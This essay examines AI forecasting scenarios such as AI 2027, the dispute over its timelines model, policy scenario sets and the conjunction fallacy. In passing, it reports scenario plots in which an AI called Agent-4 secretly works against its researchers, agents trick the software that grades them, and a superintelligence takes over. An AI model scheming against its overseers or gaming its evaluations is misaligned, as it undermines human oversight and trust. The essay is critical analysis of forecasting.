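Kokotajlo often kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He called the story his "best guess", meaning that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, and he expected reality to diverge from it quickly. He had planned to continue it to superintelligence or extinction but stopped at 2026. Much of the story held up well, although, as Astral Codex Ten notes, AI beat people at *Diplomacy* in 2022, three years earlier than in the story.

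### AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. They again worked forward in stages, but with much more help. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The forecasting company FutureSearch made independent forecasts of timelines, revenue and "takeoff", the speed at which AI improves once it does much of the research itself. Separate supplements explain the team's own forecasts. The team also offered $100 for each error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

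More than a dozen tabletop exercises also informed the story. In the current version of the exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the development of AGI. They begin in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last part of the story that is close to a robust prediction.

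Most exercises end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some and not in others. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises end in a world war. The published story has only two endings. AI either kills everyone or doesn't, depending on what the government does. The exercises suggest a wider range of outcomes, but the share that end in war doesn't measure the probability of war, because it depends on the players and the rules.

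AI 2027 presents its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 as more reliable than those for later years. The earlier forecasts mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research enough to change those trends, and within that year it goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly a median guess but says progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

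### How a number drives the plot

In the early 2026 entry of AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for its own research and makes "algorithmic progress 50% faster" than it would without AI. The AI Futures Project calls this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5. OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, counting the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, while the rest comes from more computing power. If the two halves simply add up, AI progress as a whole is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 times as fast.

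Much of the later plot depends on this multiplier. By stealing Agent-1, China could speed up its own research by nearly 50%, so OpenBrain has to take security more seriously. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. China steals Agent-2 a month later. If the multiplier had stayed at 1.1, China would have had much less reason to steal a model, and the scenario's 2027 would have looked much more like its 2026.

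Other precise numbers hardly affect the story. The thieves copy Agent-2 from 25 servers in under five minutes. The scenario gives the file size as 2.5 terabytes for 5 trillion "half-precision" parameters, but half precision normally takes two bytes per parameter, so the file would be 10 terabytes. At the stated limit of one gigabyte per second per server, the theft would then take nearly seven minutes, and the rest of the story could stay the same.

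### The dispute over the timelines model

*AI 2027* also came with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and argued that the model's basic structure had little support. One of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon at 80% success, set at 15 minutes in 2025. It projects this horizon forward to the threshold for a superhuman coder, then adjusts for the cost of running such a system and for AI's help with research.

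In the simpler version, the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is D and each doubling is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

With 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching Lifland's threshold of ten years takes about 16 doublings. His co-author on the timelines forecast, Nikola Jurkovic, chose 1.5 months, which takes about 10. Before the later adjustments, this gives the following waits:

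| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but in the superexponential version it adds only eight months. As n grows, the formula approaches D/a, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months from any starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full model's most likely date was still in mid-2026, though its median was 2035. titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but wants evidence for choosing this one.

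The authors' main inputs had very different kinds of support:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurements, without their margin of error |
| Initial doubling time | 4.5 months (80% interval: 2.5 to 9) | Judgment, informed by METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024–2025 |
| Shape of the curve | About 40% for each version | Mostly judgment |
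| Shortening of each doubling | 10% | Judgment, with no uncertainty in the original model |
| Threshold | 1.5 months or 10 years | Judgment |

The wait depends heavily on the 10% figure. With Lifland's threshold, lowering that figure to 5% extends the wait from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% shortens the wait to 28.

The authors argued that longer tasks require fewer new skills, so going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. That is consistent with a 10% reduction per doubling, because each step covers about six doublings and 0.9^6 is roughly one half. But "twice as easy" is a guess. titotal suspects the opposite for language models, since they have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. The faster recent trend is also weak support, because it rests on few data points and could reflect a one-time gain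 from new training methods.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo and awarded titotal $500. He agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, about shorter delays before companies release their models, and to correct a graph that didn't show a typical run. He also conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". But he defended using judgment, arguing that the data don't cover every factor that matters. This is a fair point, since leaving out a factor amounts to guessing that it has no effect.

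He had already revised the model before titotal published the critique, and the new version included uncertainty about the 10%. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change his and Kokotajlo's overall median, but later added that it might. By January 2026, both expected AGI later than they had when *AI 2027* came out.

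*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model should have to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. But even by a looser standard, the model isn't independent support for 2027, because its results depend mostly on the forecaster's own judgments. FutureSearch's forecasters put their estimates into it and got a median of 2032, while the model's authors had got 2027 and 2028. Titotal's critique doesn't show that 2027 was impossible, however. Lifland estimated that even without built-in superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year would be above 10%.

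### A recommendation written as a history

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it looks like a sequel to *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to control AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, explains the scenario's rules. The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country has to behave believably and will cheat when it has a reason to. So the plan still contains conditional forecasts, such as that China would accept a joint agreement if the United States offered one. In the story, China accepts because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

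This scenario's plot is also based on numerical estimates. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The two governments therefore have roughly that long to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If inspectors missed many more chips, the governments would have less time.

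*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes Krier's objection that a scenario fixes some assumptions in advance and can easily favour a particular outcome. This risk is greater in a plan than in a forecast, because a plan's authors want readers to prefer its outcome. The project did include alternatives, but co-author Kokotajlo says he gave them less detail and left their endings open. Readers therefore can't compare the main plan with the alternatives on equal terms.

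### Combining uncertainties into several futures

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, gives policymakers five futures to plan for. The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. Planners call this method of combining and pruning "morphological analysis".

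The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations of whole-number scores, so the five published stories are a tiny selection. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. The scores marked "about" are approximate readings from a chart:

| Uncertainty | What a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work | 1 | 1 |
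| Distribution and access | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier | 3 | 5 |
| Security | AI acts as intended and severe misuse is rarer | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | AI is part of most businesses and daily life, with great autonomy | 1 | About 3 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | About 2–3 |
| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | About 2 |

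The authors then have to find causes that connect the scores. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limits in computing power, data and existing model designs. AI companies' valuations fall in 2028, many start-ups fail, and the survivors focus on selling cheaper products. Businesses hesitate to give AI much autonomy because it remains unreliable and they could be liable for its mistakes. This limits both economic growth and job losses, which mostly affect junior staff. AI helps defenders fix software about as fast as it helps attackers break in, so security stays fairly good.

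Open Frontier has the same capability score but a different history. War or political conflict disrupts the chip supply, and freely downloadable models, which criminals also use, nearly catch up with the best private ones. Comparing the two scenarios shows policymakers that slower technical progress wouldn't necessarily mean less disruption.

Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It still can't reliably handle open-ended projects or produce many new insights.

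### Five storylines with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combined this method with year-by-year writing. Its researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. They pruned the 512 possible combinations of answers and grouped the rest into about ten broad futures. They then drafted each future year by year and, after expert feedback, settled on five main scenarios with two endings each.

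One of the team's pruning rules removed 128 of the 512 combinations by excluding every future with an escalating US–China AI race but no automated AI research. The team reasoned that governments would be unlikely to race without the gains from automated research. But a government might also race for an advantage it expects but does not yet have. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful for policy, not because it considered them unlikely. The share of published scenarios that contain misuse is therefore not an estimate of how likely misuse is.

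*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents its scenarios as finished stories. In one, "The Plateau", companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. By late 2025 accountants use specialised agents every day, but general-purpose agents still lose track during long tasks. In 2027 a leading company makes a last attempt with five times the computing power of any public model.

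The two endings differ in how this training run turns out. In "A Bright Winter" the run brings only modest gains, AI share prices collapse and many start-ups fail. Smaller, cheaper models keep spreading, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and by 2029 AI is a useful everyday tool. In "Decentralised Mayhem" the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, people remove its safeguards, and automated hacking spreads. The shared beginning shows readers how much can depend on one result that nobody knows in advance.

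The team worked out the stories before adding numbers for computing power and AI research ability, so the numbers illustrate the stories and are not evidence for them. It assumed that the computing power used for the largest training run would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" and 3.5-fold a year in its fastest scenario. Projected trends did more to shape the plot of *AI 2027*, at least for 2025 and 2026.

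The two approaches are also not fully independent. The Centre drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story, used *AI 2027*'s estimates as an upper limit for computing power, and included Kokotajlo and Lifland among its 20 outside experts. Any resemblance between the Centre's fast scenarios and *AI 2027* therefore adds little support to either.

### What policy scenarios leave out

Neither set of policy scenarios gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts them outside the scope of its report, and the Centre for Future Generations considered them but decided to focus on the decisions that lead to each future. Leaving probabilities out helps planners take an unlikely but dangerous future seriously, but it also means they can't use the scenarios alone to decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

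A set of scenarios can still imply that some are more likely than others. The British report's main findings include the expectation that a few large companies will continue to dominate frontier AI. This makes Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete, look less likely, even though the report gives all five scenarios equal standing.

The British scenarios also exclude any new action by the UK government. A department can then add a policy to each scenario and ask what would change. If a policy to retrain workers would help in Slow Burn but fail in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, officials know that the policy depends on how capable AI becomes. But the government will respond to AI in some way, so none of the five scenarios is a forecast for Britain.

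The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could spread slowly because of high costs, laws or public distrust, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios covers that future in full, so a department that worries about it would have to write its own scenario.

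## What asking for a year-by-year scenario tests

Government planners use scenarios to test policies. In arguments about AI, people also use them to test predictions, by asking forecasters to write down what they expect to happen each year. The reasoning is that a forecast has content only to the extent that it rules something out. A year-by-year scenario can show whether the forecast rules anything out, whether its parts are consistent, where two people start to disagree, and which early signs would count against it.

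### What a claim rules out

The claim "AI will transform the economy within a few decades" is consistent with an economic boom in 2028, a crash that year, or ten years of slow progress, so almost nothing that happens before the 2040s could show it was wrong. *AI 2027* took more of a risk by predicting that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) defended the figure by noting that 1% had recently named climate change. If 15% name AI, everyone will know within months that this prediction was wrong.

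Nobody expects every detail of a scenario to come true, so ruling something out is a matter of degree. If A and B are rival forecasts and E is something that happens, then

odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E if A is right) / P(E if B is right)

An event supports one forecast over its rival if that forecast assigned it a higher probability. If both assigned it the same probability, it favors neither. If a forecaster can't say even roughly how likely the event was on their view, nobody can calculate how much it supports either forecast.

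Authors also care about some entries much more than others. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he wasn't confident Vance would even run. A different winner would be very little evidence against the rest of the story. Readers can't always tell from a scenario which entries matter most to its authors, so it helps to ask them which ones they would bet on.

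The UK Government Office for Science says its five scenarios for 2030 aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each, so hardly any outcome could show the set to be wrong.

### Whether the parts fit together

A year-by-year scenario has to describe computing power, money, jobs and politics that are compatible in each year. The forum post *Comments on "AI 2027"* tests the spending. It starts with the $4 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, then assumes that spending grows 2.6-fold a year until 2028 and 1.7-fold a year after that. It derives the second rate from *AI 2027*'s assumptions. At these rates, one company would spend $70 billion in 2027, $183 billion in 2028 and $528 billion in 2030. The 2028 figure is more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide invested in business software in 2024.

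The critic concludes that spending can't grow like this for long. If current growth produces superhuman coders by 2027, the scenario might come true, but if they need one more year of growth, the money could run out and AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later. An *AI 2027* author replied that such an abrupt end to the growth was unlikely, because revenue and investment would keep growing if AGI were close. The comparison with venture capital is also rather narrow, since governments and profitable technology companies can fund research too. The two sides could have this argument only because the scenario had dates, since a forecast of transformation "within a few decades" is too vague to check against the money available.

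Authors also find such problems in their own drafts. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes an early version of the team's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, in which both countries would pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The team realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what it wanted governments to do now.

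In one of the team's war games, the players used very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors, which nobody had planned for. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made an agreement much easier to enforce. The president also used the detectors to test his own staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Reliable lie detectors may never exist, but an author who includes AI that does all scientific research and leaves politics as it is today has probably not thought through the consequences.

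### Where two forecasts part

Two people who write dated scenarios can look for the year in which their scenarios diverge. Kokotajlo gives the example of two writers who agree about the next three years, but then one expects an explosion in AI's abilities and the other expects gradual economic change. They then know what they disagree about and roughly when they will find out who is right.

Kokotajlo's team made this kind of comparison with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who compare AI to electricity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and expect its largest effects to take decades. In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop and looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. Their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), defines "strong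 AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

The two teams disagree about what will happen when AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo's team expects progress to accelerate dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. Most events before then will fit both views about equally well, so they will provide little evidence for either side. The two teams are trying to develop measures that would distinguish their predictions sooner.

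A single step can sometimes be narrowed down further. Kokotajlo's team estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, and about one year with it. Steve Newman, a critic, put the required speed-up at about 250 times and objected that one slow part of the research would be enough to prevent it. His argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

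speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how much faster that share becomes. If AI does 99% of the work instantly and the other 1% takes as long as before, research as a whole is only 100 times faster. A speed-up of 250 times requires the slow part to be less than 0.4% of the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply the team endorsed, answered that once AI was better than the best researchers at every task, none would be left for humans, and the remaining bottleneck would be computing power for experiments. He thinks that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful, though he acknowledges this is a large extrapolation. The disagreement about a hundred years of progress in one year therefore depends largely on how far good judgement can replace computing power. Researchers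 could start studying that now, for example by comparing what the best and the average researcher achieve with the same number of chips.

Early signs are harder to agree on. When Kokotajlo's team invited sceptics to bet, most of the offers amounted to bets on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. One accepted bet, with Diego Basch, is for $100 at even odds on whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. Such a bet commits both sides, but nobody will learn much from it before the deadline. The team asked for bets on other things, including what would happen if an explosion did occur.

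### One claim written out to 2035

The claim about transforming the economy needs a threshold before anyone can test it. Here, "transform" means that AI does a fifth of the work people were paid to do in 2025. Two invented forecasters both give 2035 as their median date for reaching that threshold. One expects a research-first path, in which AI companies use AI mainly to speed up their own research and other businesses change little until the early 2030s. The other expects an adoption-first path, in which models improve slowly but businesses give them more work every year.

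Each cell below shows the research-first figure before the slash and the adoption-first figure after it. Both paths start with AI doing 1% of the work at the end of 2026.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | Different and checkable by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2025's paid work done by AI | 1.5% / 3% | 2% / 5% | 3% / 9% | 6% / 13% | 20% / 20% | Roughly, from surveys |
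| Points added to yearly productivity growth since the previous date | 0.5 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 2.3 | 5.5 / 2.8 | Yes, from official statistics |
| Speed of AI research (1 = without AI's help) | 2 / 1.3 | 3 / 1.4 | 6 / 1.5 | 20 / 1.7 | 100 / 2 | Only if companies publish it |
| Yearly growth in the leading company's research spending | 100% / 10% | 100% / 10% | 50% / 10% | 50% / 10% | 50% / 10% | Yes, if it publishes accounts |
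| Main political dispute about AI | Security / jobs | Security / jobs | Security / jobs | Security / jobs | Jobs / jobs | Yes, but it takes judgement |

The productivity figures follow from the share of work that AI does. If AI does a share s of the old work at almost no cost, and people move to other work that is just as productive, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). In the adoption-first path, the share grows from 1% to 5% in two years, so output per hour rises by a factor of 0.99/0.95 over that period, or about 2.1% a year.

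This is more than most people would expect from "gradual" change. Someone who expects steady adoption and a date of 2035 also has to expect a clear rise in productivity growth by 2028. Otherwise, they need a later date or a sudden acceleration. The research-first path has a different weakness, because spending doubles in 2027 and again in 2028 while AI does only 2% of the work. Anyone who proposes this path has to explain who would fund that spending.

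Productivity is the most useful early test. If productivity would grow 1.5% a year without AI, the research-first path implies growth of 2.0% a year in 2027 and 2028, and the adoption-first path implies 3.6%. Recessions and revisions make such figures noisy. If each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, growth of 2.2% would be about 4.5 times as likely on the research-first path. An observer who had thought the two paths equally likely should then give the research-first path 82%, assuming that one of them is right. If AI research has barely accelerated by then, that would count against both paths and make 2035 look too early, but none of these outcomes would refute the original claim.

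Published scenarios contain entries of the same kind. The adoption-first path resembles the "Plateau" story in *The future of AI*, the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In "Plateau", software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, and progress in AI's abilities has levelled off further by late 2026. The second entry already looks doubtful, because METR's measurements rose quickly in the first half of 2026. A reader who thought "Plateau" the most likely of the Centre's stories would have had evidence against it within eighteen months.

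### Takeover, abundance and ordinary diffusion

People tend to demand details from predictions they dislike. AI Impacts tried to avoid this in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which was set up to collect short future histories. Its first stated purpose is to check whether abstract views have plausible concrete versions, and the project description mentions both extinction scenarios and proposals for safety.

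Among predictions of rapid takeover, *AI 2027* does well on dates and quantities but less well on visible signs, because most of the crucial research in it happens in secret. If 2027 looks ordinary, a believer can say that the intelligence explosion is happening out of sight, although Basch's bet limits how long that excuse can last. Readers have also found steps that don't fit the rest of the scenario. In one ending, researchers discover that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them and cut it off from the memory its copies share. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why such a capable system didn't anticipate this and resist. Kokotajlo called it a good objection and suggested, among other explanations, that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but poor at office politics.

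Predictions of abundance have often skipped the difficult steps. Kokotajlo complains that Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" has no dates and assumes that companies have already made AI safe. Sam Altman's mid-2025 post described successive years, but Kokotajlo found little in it about how to make AI safe or who would control it. Kokotajlo is not a neutral judge of his rivals, though readers can check his claim about the missing dates.

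The same gap appears in plans for the economy. Earlier waves of automation made people richer, and displaced workers found new jobs, so a government might plan to rely on retraining again. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks what happens after AI can do all office work. The government would have to say how many manual and personal-service jobs there would be for displaced office workers, and how long it would take AI researchers to build robots that can do those jobs too. There may be good answers, but the comparison with earlier automation doesn't provide them.

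Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to write a year-by-year scenario. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they report that Kokotajlo's team often asks them to describe 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of a scenario as a flaw in the pair's view. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting makes sense only for people who already share the team's worldview. They think the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do, so their account is as much a recommendation as a prediction.

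That is a reasonable objection to describing a single future, but a scenario can state which choices it assumes, as Plan A does. The more serious problem is that their central thesis excludes very little. It holds that AI affects society when people deploy it, which takes many steps and gives people many chances to influence the result. They describe this thesis as "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", and write that a breakthrough in AI's abilities tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. A thesis this weak would be compatible with both slow and quite fast change.

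But Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that rule out as much as many of those in *AI 2027*. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Metaculus's best bots were already close to its professional forecasters in early 2026, so events may soon test the first prediction. In the joint statement, they say they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. Most of these predictions, though, don't specify what should happen along the way.

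Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides AI's development and spread into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. A forecaster could attach a number and a date to each stage, for example by estimating the share of hospitals that will have reorganised a department around AI by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Checking such forecasts against events would help to show who is right.

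### Who has asked for scenarios and who has answered

Kokotajlo issued one of the earliest calls for dated AI scenarios in June 2021, while helping AI Impacts organise an online event. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explained that participants would write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's work and then revise. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" AI Impacts held two small workshops. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the project, but he recalls that many others produced ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a character in 2035.

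*AI 2027* came with a $2,500 prize meant to attract better rival scenarios. The AI Futures Project named three earlier scenarios that would have qualified: "AI and Leviathan", "A History of The Future" and "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years". By mid-2025 about 15 people had entered, and Kokotajlo considered most of the entries poor. In one, life continued as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, a speech by the Pope led to world government. Kokotajlo marked down both the pessimistic scenario and the optimistic one as implausible.

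"An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", a substantial response by Yitzi, describes a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests that slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo's team agreed that this could happen. It had left such shocks out of *AI 2027* because each was less likely than not. But if each of the three has a 30% chance and they are independent, there is a 66% chance of at least one and only a 3% chance of all three. So the team didn't rule out a crash by omitting it, and Yitzi's combination of all three shocks is also unlikely.

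Kokotajlo would most like to hear from staff at AI companies and people who are more optimistic than he is. He suspects that the staff are too busy, and that many others avoid writing scenarios because nobody can criticise a forecast they never wrote down. Writing a scenario can also take months. He estimates that *What 2026 looks like* took him about two months at half-time, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. But a useful scenario can be much shorter. At some of the team's workshops, participants wrote for three hours, and the organisers then hung the results on a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest.

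The small number of entries doesn't show that other views of AI are incoherent. People with a strong view of their own ran and judged the contest, and $2,500 is very little for several months of work. A critic can also find an error in *AI 2027* without having an alternative scenario.

### Knowing the outcome without the path

A beginner playing a chess master can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict any of the master's moves. Perhaps people can similarly know that AI will transform the economy, or defeat humanity, without knowing how. If so, it would be unfair to demand a scenario from them, because that asks for the steps when they can predict only the outcome.

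A large record of earlier games justifies the chess prediction. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated d points below their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 800 points, that is about 1%. The prediction also has plenty of content. It excludes a win for the beginner, the end of the game will settle it, and signs such as the beginner losing pieces should appear well before then.

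No such record exists for superintelligence. The analogy of a beginner playing a master may support the last step of a takeover story, in which a far more capable AI wins a contest that has already started. It doesn't show when such an AI will exist, whether its goals will conflict with people's, or whether people will give it enough access to act. Those are the steps on which forecasters disagree.

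Optimists and sceptics both argue from past patterns, for example that workers have always found new jobs or that important technologies have always taken decades to spread. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the second argument, that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". Both patterns have some support, but it comes from a few cases, such as electricity and computers, and AI might differ from those in the way that matters. Anyone who uses such a pattern should be able to say which past cases it covers and why AI belongs with them.

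Forecasters are more likely to know an outcome without knowing the path to it when the outcome is broad. The joint statement compares predicting AI's effects in detail with asking someone in 1990 how the internet would change society. A sensible person could have expected large changes and still missed whole categories of them. But they could have estimated how many households would be online in 1995 and 2000, and a low enough number would have counted against their prediction of large changes. So it is fairer to ask forecasters for quantities when they can't describe events.

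Someone who uses the chess argument is defending an empty claim if they can't name a deadline, a quantity or any observation that would make them less confident. The argument is especially suspicious if they offer intermediate predictions while these come true, then fall back on it when one fails. A failed prediction should lower their confidence, just as a beginner who is a rook ahead after thirty moves should become less sure of losing.

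### What success and failure show

A coherent, dated scenario shows that a forecaster's claim has content, but not that the claim is probable. A story in which a series of precisely dated accidents ends the world in 2029 would easily pass this test, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction company, which is necessary for getting the contract but not sufficient.

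The lack of a scenario is weak evidence that a claim is empty unless the person tried to write one. Suppose 95% of people with empty claims never write a scenario, and neither do 80% of people whose claims have content, because they are busy or don't want to be held to it. Someone who thought the two kinds of claim equally likely should then raise the probability that a claim is empty from 50% to only 54% when there is no scenario. If the person spends an afternoon trying to write one and still can't get from the present to the outcome without a gap or a contradiction, that is much stronger evidence. If 80% of people with empty claims would fail this way, and 20% of the others would, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. Even then, the claim could be a sound prediction about an endpoint, but the person would have to defend it with evidence from comparable cases.

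## Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

Details make a scenario easier to test, but they also make it less likely to come true. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone, because every future that contains both also contains each of them. A story with n steps has a probability of

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the earlier steps)

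A story's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before. None of these can be above 1, so adding a step either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% a step, the chance is about 35%. If all ten steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of about 93% for the whole story to have an even chance.

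*AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. In the story, China steals the model Agent-2 in February 2027. If the theft happened in April instead, the scenario as written would be false, but little of importance would have changed. The probability of the exact story is therefore close to zero and of little interest. A useful estimate has to specify which events must happen and how close their dates must be to those in the story.

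### When multiplying makes an outcome look too unlikely

The ending of a story can be much more probable than the story as a whole. People who break a prediction into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities can overlook this in two ways, and critics call the resulting error the multiple-stage or multiple-step fallacy.

One mistake is to multiply the overall probability of each step instead of its probability given the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress will be fast. Each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it is slow. Every step then has an overall probability of 80%, and multiplying these gives 11%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance that all ten happen is 45%.

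The other mistake is to treat a step as necessary when something else could replace it. If six independent routes lead to the same outcome, and each has an 11% chance of happening, the outcome has about a 50% chance. The theft of Agent-2 matters a great deal to the plot of *AI 2027*, but a company could build superintelligence without it.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each one made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

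Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warn in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a plan for making AI safe has ten steps, and each is 95% likely to work given that the earlier ones did, the plan has about a 40% chance of failing, even though no single story about its failure would sound probable.

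### The forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman tested how detail affects judgment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Their 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Participants gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability, although it is only one of the ways the suspension could happen.

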